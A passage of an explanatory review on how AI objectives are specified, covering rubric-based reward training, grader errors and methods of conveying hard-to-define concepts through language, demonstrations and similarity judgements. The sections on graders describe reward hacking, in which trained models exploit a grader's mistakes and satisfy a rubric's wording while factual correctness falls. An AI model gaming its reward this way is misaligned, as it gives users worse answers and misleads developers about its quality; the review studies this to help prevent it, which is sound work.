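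Explicit rules can help as well. Li and colleagues added either explanations or more detailed rules to a list of five rules, and both additions reduced harmful behaviour. Explanations did more to stop one model from reinterpreting its rules to justify harm, which it did in 20% of cases with the original rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations.

### Graders that misread a criterion

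A grader's occasional mistakes can become common during training. If 100 answers fail a criterion and the grader wrongly accepts ten, those ten receive higher rewards, and the model learns to write more answers like them.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on medical and science questions. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria for which an answer had just begun to receive credit and calculated the share of that credit, by weight, that three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

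The graders' 53,447 mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. If the shop's rubric required both the deadline and the return address, for example, a grader might accept an answer with only the deadline, credit something the answer only implied, or accept a general remark about returns in place of the specific fact. The weaker grader made about seven times as many mistakes, but both graders made the three kinds in nearly the same proportions.

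Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones should prevent some of these errors. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* specifies that each criterion should cover one aspect, and uses a small program where possible, for instance to count commas. Developers can also test the grader directly. *MetaRubric* (2026) removes the evidence that a criterion requires from an answer and checks whether the answer still gets credit.

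Another option is to stop training before the grader's mistakes start making the answers worse. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the answers' probability under the model fell when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of when the scores from stronger models peaked, while the weak grader's own scores kept rising. Developers can therefore use the gap as a warning without paying for stronger graders.

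### Answers that satisfy only the wording

A more accurate grader can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical model with the stronger grader, three judges given the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

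The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. Listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated. The exact figures are uncertain because the judges were all language models and each setting had only one training run, but the pattern was the same in all four main runs.

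Earlier systems had similar problems. When Bai and colleagues trained their assistant for too long, it added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to provocative prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Models trained on checklists sometimes gave an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, without irrelevant material.

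Adding negative criteria doesn't always help. Gunjal and colleagues found that their models scored 37.2% both with and without criteria about common pitfalls. They suggest that language models are poor at predicting which mistakes will matter. In *Autorubric*, the model's answers became a third shorter, so training on written criteria doesn't always make answers longer.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step. This makes it harder for the model to exploit any one criterion, but it doesn't add any criteria that the rubric is missing. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training.

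Gunjal and colleagues' published examples contain some faults. One question asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers, and the rubric gives points for explaining how immulcifiers work. The two sample rubrics also phrase their pitfalls in opposite ways. One describes making a mistake (failing to mention a risk), while the other describes avoiding one. If a grader reads both literally and their weights have the same sign, one of the rubrics will reward the mistake.

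Reasonable criteria can also conflict. For example, an answer that covers every exception to the shop's returns policy may not fit into 80 words. The weights in the sum then determine which criterion takes priority, even if nobody chose them for that purpose.

### Weights that nobody has justified

Gunjal and colleagues hand-picked weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. Removing the importance labels slightly raised the score, from 37.2% to 38.8%. They got their best overall results by giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. With this method nobody has to choose weights, but nobody can inspect how the grader balances the criteria either.

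Fitting the weights to human choices, as Go and colleagues did, gives them a clearer basis, but requires preference labels. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from the analysis of exams. In its usual form, an answer of quality q meets criterion i with probability

P(gᵢ = 1) = 1 / [1 + exp(−aᵢ(q − bᵢ))],

where bᵢ is the criterion's difficulty and aᵢ is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. A criterion with a high aᵢ therefore counts for more. Across four sets of tasks, this method scored 1.7 points higher on average than standard training, and it gained 2.8 to 5.6 points on the hardest medical and science criteria.

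The model assumes that all the criteria measure a single underlying quality, which is doubtful when completeness and brevity conflict. How well a criterion separates answers also doesn't necessarily reflect its importance. Whether an answer mentions a rare but dangerous side effect may be only weakly related to its general quality, yet matter more to a patient than anything else in the rubric.

### Fewer human labels, more computation

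How much human work written criteria save depends on who writes them. Bai and colleagues needed only 16 principles, while clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench. Having a language model write the criteria removes most of this work, but Gunjal and colleagues still relied on reference answers for their best results.

Grading also takes a lot of computation. In the checklist study, a grader scored each of two answers to every request 25 times on each checklist item. The one requirement the researchers added to every checklist therefore needed about 6.5 million scores over 130,000 requests. Grading took roughly four days on eight H100 processors, while training each model on the results took about three hours. Using five scores per item instead of 25 reduced the grading time to 40 hours, but results on difficult constraints were less consistent.

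A cheaper grader can undo some of the benefit. GPT-4o-mini costs much less to run than GPT-OSS-120B, but models exploited it most. In Mu and colleagues' tests, a grader about the size of GPT-4 averaged 94% accuracy on the yes/no statements, while one trained with about 0.5% as much computation averaged 75%.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more promising result from a probe, a small scoring component attached to a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Grading during training took 2.2 hours with the probe and 23.5 hours with an eight-billion-parameter grader that wrote out its judgements. In 100 blind comparisons, people preferred the model trained with the probe 72 times and the untrained model six times. The comparisons did not include the model trained with the larger grader, so it remains unclear whether the faster grading leads to worse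 answers.

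## Concepts that people cannot put into words

Rubrics, prompts and language corrections require someone to put a concept into words, and people often can't do this completely. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* recognised better legal documents more reliably by comparing them than by scoring them against a rubric. A robot's owner may want it to hand over a mug "comfortably" but be unable to define the word. The owner could instead show examples or say which of the robot's movements feel alike.

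### Showing and telling between people

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) compared language with demonstration in an online game. A learner had eight seconds to collect coloured shapes, each worth plus or minus one point, without knowing their values. A teacher who could see the values then either sent chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner had to give the value of each of the eight kinds of object (pink or blue, square or triangle, solid or hollow).

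In the first experiment, 208 pairs played with rules at three levels of complexity. The simplest rules depended on one feature, such as colour. Under one harder rule, solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes were valuable. Learners did worse on harder rules with both methods, but the decline was significantly steeper with demonstrations. Those who learned from demonstrations also tended to infer rules that were too simple, although the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.045).

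If each of eight kinds of object can have one of two values, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A teacher who collects objects of three kinds shows the value of those three, which leaves 2⁵ = 32 rules. The objects that the teacher does not collect provide some evidence too, but the teacher may have run out of time. The phrase "solid pink and hollow blue" leaves only one rule.

The second experiment, with 284 pairs, tested whether language had worked well because teachers could name these features. Some teachers saw the objects' values and positions but not their colours, shapes or fill, so they had to write messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative". These teachers wrote more, but their learners did much worse. Removing the features had little effect on demonstrations. Three quarters of all demonstrations achieved the highest possible score for the round, so teachers mostly taught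 by playing well, which doesn't require knowing what the learner sees. Teachers could easily demonstrate the harder rule, but learners had difficulty because they had to work it out themselves.

In an earlier version of the game, which Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) described in a paper also called *Show or Tell?*, players without a teacher averaged 59 points. Learners whose teachers used chat but couldn't see the colours and shapes also averaged 59, so the messages gave them practically no help. Learners whose teachers had the same restricted view but gave demonstrations averaged 105.

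Language works very well when both teacher and student can name the features. In an experiment in *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet* (Chopra, Tessler and Goodman, 2019), teachers learned to recognise imaginary creatures from 50 labelled examples and then explained the concept to students in a chat. The students scored only 5.3 percentage points lower than their teachers on new creatures and spent 57 seconds less on learning. Part of the time difference may come from the design, since teachers had to click on all 50 examples. Students fell furthest behind on concepts for which a few teachers missed the obvious word, such as one teacher who described bugs without wings as "like a worm".

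The students also picked up their teachers' mistakes, so a clear explanation can convey a wrong concept. On 50 test creatures, students disagreed with their own teacher 11.1 times on average and with other teachers of the same concept 13.5 times.

Difficulty had a similar effect in the simulations in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), where artificial agents learned better from demonstrations when the task was easy and from language when it was hard. Teachers can also combine the two. In *A Picture is Worth 7.17 Words*, Moskvichev, Tikhonov and Steyvers (2019) propose a model of teaching that assumes words set rough limits on a category and examples make finer adjustments. For the mug, "slowly, at chest height" would rule out most bad handovers, and a few demonstrations could show exactly how slowly.

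All the human experiments used concepts built from features with ordinary names, so they provide little evidence about concepts like "comfortable" that are hard to put into words. Sumers and colleagues point out that teachers of music, dance, cooking and sport rely heavily on demonstration, even though these fields have large specialized vocabularies.

### How much a definition conveys between models

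Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested 1,270 concepts that people use to judge texts, including jokes, stories and peer reviews. They measured how much of each concept one language model could pass to another:

1. The first model, the transmitter, receives a definition of the concept and labels texts "yes" or "no".
2. The second model, the receiver, sees about 30 of the labelled texts but not the definition. It writes a rule that would explain the labels.
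3. The transmitter applies this rule to texts that the receiver hasn't seen.
4. A program compares the resulting labels, m′, with those from the original definition, m.

The score is the mutual information between the two sets of labels, in bits:

I(m; m′) = Σ p(m, m′) log₂ [p(m, m′) / (p(m) p(m′))].

Suppose each set of answers is half "yes" and half "no". If the sets agree on 90% of the texts, the score is 0.53 bits. At 60% agreement it is 0.03, and at 50% it is zero. The score is also zero if the definition leads the transmitter to answer "no" to everything, because there is nothing to recover.

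This score doesn't use human labels, so two models can score well with a rule that people would reject. Where human labels existed, higher scores tended to go with more accurate labelling (correlations between 0.37 and 0.68).

Spangher and colleagues searched for the best wording of each definition and repeated the test with 14 models of 1.2 billion to 73 billion parameters. They then fitted a curve to show how recovery changed with model capability. As a benchmark, they used how well the best models conveyed simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

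| As models became more capable, recovery… | Concepts | What these concepts often involve |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the benchmark | 321 | Patterns within a short passage, such as a setup and punchline |
| Was still rising | 884 | The structure of a whole text, such as a consistent fictional world |
| Levelled off below the benchmark | 65 | Knowledge of social groups and identities, such as the target of a satire |

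The 65 "bounded" concepts are those that models may be unable to put into words, but the count depends heavily on how the models' capability is measured. It is 12 under one alternative measure and 273 under another. The choice of texts also matters. Only 17 of the 41 bounded concepts about humour had a defined score on jokes from Reddit. Recovery improved on published humour, which suggests that the Reddit jokes often lacked the cases needed to tell one concept from another.

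### Adding examples to the definition

If a concept is hard to define, examples might convey what the definition leaves out. Spangher and colleagues tested this on 449 concepts by adding four examples to the transmitter's definition, two positive and two negative. In one version the transmitter wrote the examples itself, and in another they were real texts drawn at random from those it had already labelled. The table shows average recovery in bits for five of the seven models, each acting as both transmitter and receiver. The Phi-4 results cover only 389 of the concepts.

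| Model | Definition alone | Change with self-written examples | Change with real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.042 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Phi-4 | 0.035 | −0.008 | −0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.036 | 0.000 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.037 | +0.003 | +0.007 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.043 | +0.001 | +0.007 |

Recovery was low to begin with, at 0.043 bits, which corresponds to about 62% agreement for evenly split labels. For the three largest models, real examples helped slightly and self-written ones made almost no difference. With real examples, only four concepts improved by more than the noise on both Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, about as many as expected by chance.

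The small benefit of real examples seems to have little to do with unspoken knowledge. Given only the definition, Llama-3.3-70B answered "no" to every test text for 121 of the 449 concepts. It gave some "yes" answers for 39 of these when given real examples, and for 25 when given self-written ones.

Some of the self-written examples contradicted the model's own reading of the definition. For "absurdism", three models each wrote two texts meant to be absurdist and two meant not to be, then labelled all four as absurdist when given only the definition. The likely reason is that they applied the definition far too broadly, as Llama-3.3-70B did in a separate test when it labelled 130 of 148 ordinary jokes as absurdist. Across all the concepts, Llama-3.3-70B labelled 82% of its own examples the way it had written them. The smallest model tested did so for 51%, no better than guessing.

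An author's voice seems easier to show than to describe, so the researchers gave models either a description of a humour writer's voice or six pieces by that writer and six by others. The models then had to recognise other pieces by the same writer. Averaged over the two largest models in each of two families, the examples raised accuracy by only 2.2 percentage points.

In the experiments, the receiver could also pass on examples instead of writing a rule. With Llama-3.3-70B, four examples recovered 0.030 bits, and a written rule recovered 0.043 bits. These results cover at most a few dozen examples per concept, so they don't rule out learning from hundreds or thousands, as reward models do.

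### Judging which behaviours are alike

*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a way for people to teach a robot features without naming or demonstrating them. In this method, Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning, a person sees three trajectories and picks the two that are most alike. The method relies on people grouping movements by the features that matter to them, even when the movements look different. For example, a person might group two handovers that feel equally comfortable, although one comes from the left and the other from the right.

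A neural network φ turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers. The distance between two trajectories is

d(ξ₁, ξ₂) = ‖φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)‖²,

and if the person says that A and B are more alike than either is to C, training minimises

L = max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0) + max(d(B, A) − d(B, C) + α, 0).

C must be further away by at least the margin α. Suppose α = 1 and the network places A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 2). The squared distances are 1 between A and B, 4 between A and C, and 5 between B and C. Both terms of the loss are zero, so the network's placement already matches the person's judgment. If the person had instead paired A with C, the loss would be max(4 − 1 + 1, 0) + max(4 − 5 + 1, 0) = 4, and training would move A closer to C and away from B.

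A second network then learns the reward from preference comparisons, using φ's output in place of the raw state. One set of similarity answers can serve many tasks and people, because the questions aren't about what anyone wants. Each answer is also one of three options, so it carries up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, compared with one bit for a preference comparison.

Bobu and colleagues tested SIRL on a small grid world and a simulated seven-joint arm, each with four true features. They compared it with networks that had first learned from preference comparisons, networks that had first learned to reconstruct trajectories without human input, and networks with no prior training. With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL's output predicted the true features best in both settings, and the rewards built on it were the most accurate. With only 100 answers on the arm, it had no advantage. The network with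 no prior training often did better than those that had first learned from preferences, probably because the preference-trained networks had picked up spurious correlations.

Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions about a simulated arm near a table and a laptop. A network trained on their pooled answers predicted the two true features twice as well as an untrained one. It also predicted their preferences significantly better (p = 0.025), including for people whose similarity answers the researchers left out of training (p = 0.043). These gains were much smaller than in simulation, and the study did not compare SIRL with the other trained methods.

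The study's task was also easier than teaching "comfortable" would be, because the researchers told participants which two features mattered. Some still struggled to decide which movements were alike when one pair matched in height and another in distance from the laptop. Others changed their judgement when they changed the viewing angle. φ's outputs are also unnamed numbers, so an owner who dislikes the result can answer more questions but can't tell the robot which number to ignore.

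### When a concept can be stated

How well a word conveys a concept depends largely on whether the teacher and learner use it in the same way. A choreographer can tell an experienced dancer to make a movement more elegant, and may get the intended change because both have used the word for the same things. A beginner will probably learn more from watching. A robot is like the beginner unless it can link "elegant" to measurable features such as the smoothness of a movement. Demonstrations, comparisons and similarity judgements can all help convey a concept when the learner doesn't understand the word for it.

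None of them can make up for a missing sensor. Whether a handover is comfortable may depend on the pressure on the person's fingers. If the robot records only positions, a gentle handover and a forceful one can look identical, so the robot can't learn the difference from any number of examples. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu and colleagues define how well a robot's representation matches a person's by how closely a simple transformation of the robot's can reproduce the person's. No transformation can recover information that the robot's sensors never recorded. In the game with coloured shapes, demonstrations still worked when the teacher couldn't see the colours, but the learner could always see them.

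A word's meaning can also depend on the situation. A comfortable distance from a stranger in a corridor is too far for helping someone out of a chair. A definition can include this exception if someone thinks of it. If no one does, people can judge complete scenes instead, as they did for calibrated features, but examples from the corridor alone would be as misleading as a definition written only for the corridor.

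When teachers mean different things by a word, pooling their answers can produce a concept that none of them holds. If one person means "simple" by "elegant" and another means "ornate", a single definition can match only one of them, and mixed examples may teach the robot that neither quality matters. Learning shared features but a separate reward for each person, as SIRL does, can handle this kind of disagreement, but only if the similarity questions bring out both qualities.

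People's agreement on a concept poorly predicts whether language models can pass it on. Spangher and colleagues found studies of human agreement for 37 of their 65 bounded concepts, and people agreed moderately or strongly on 76% of those concepts. For example, trained annotators largely agreed on whom a dark-humour meme targeted (kappa 0.72). Such studies also covered 679 of the concepts that models passed on successfully or with growing success, and people agreed poorly on 53% of those. The comparison is rough because a language model found the studies and their definitions didn't always match.

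### Whether better language models will remove the limit

The optimistic view is that most concepts only seem hard to state because the listener knows too little. In the articulation experiments, 95% of the concepts either had reached the benchmark or were still improving as models became more capable. More capable models also needed less description. For a concept about concise wording, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters needed only the name, while one with 8 billion needed the name and a definition, and one with 3 billion needed the name, a definition and an explanation to reach about the same recovery. If people can agree on the target of a satire, a model that knows enough about the social setting should be able to learn it too.

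The same result also supports the pessimistic view, because a model that needs only a concept's name fills in the rest of the definition without the user seeing what it added. When people disagree about a concept but two models pass it to each other easily, the models may simply share one interpretation. A weak model's question about what "comfortable" means, or its obvious mistake, at least alerts the user to the gap. A stronger model may produce handovers that would suit most people, so an owner with a stiff shoulder discovers the assumption only when a handover hurts.

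Spangher and colleagues' test of GPT-5.6 is weaker evidence for the pessimists than it seems. The test measured how closely GPT-5.6, a much more capable model than the original 14, agreed with the other models' consensus, and all 65 bounded concepts stayed below the benchmark. On the simple checkable rules, GPT-5.6 also agreed with the consensus less than the best of the other models did, although it was more accurate than they were. Its low scores on the bounded concepts could therefore mean that it understood them either worse or better than the others.

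Better models will probably remove much of the limit that comes from missing vocabulary and background knowledge. But they can't infer whose comfort matters if neither the instruction nor the situation reveals it, although they could ask. Spangher and colleagues suggest that some of the bounded concepts may depend on an unstated standpoint like this. They could test this by adding the standpoint to the definition or by choosing examples that separate each concept from its nearest neighbour, but they have not yet done either.
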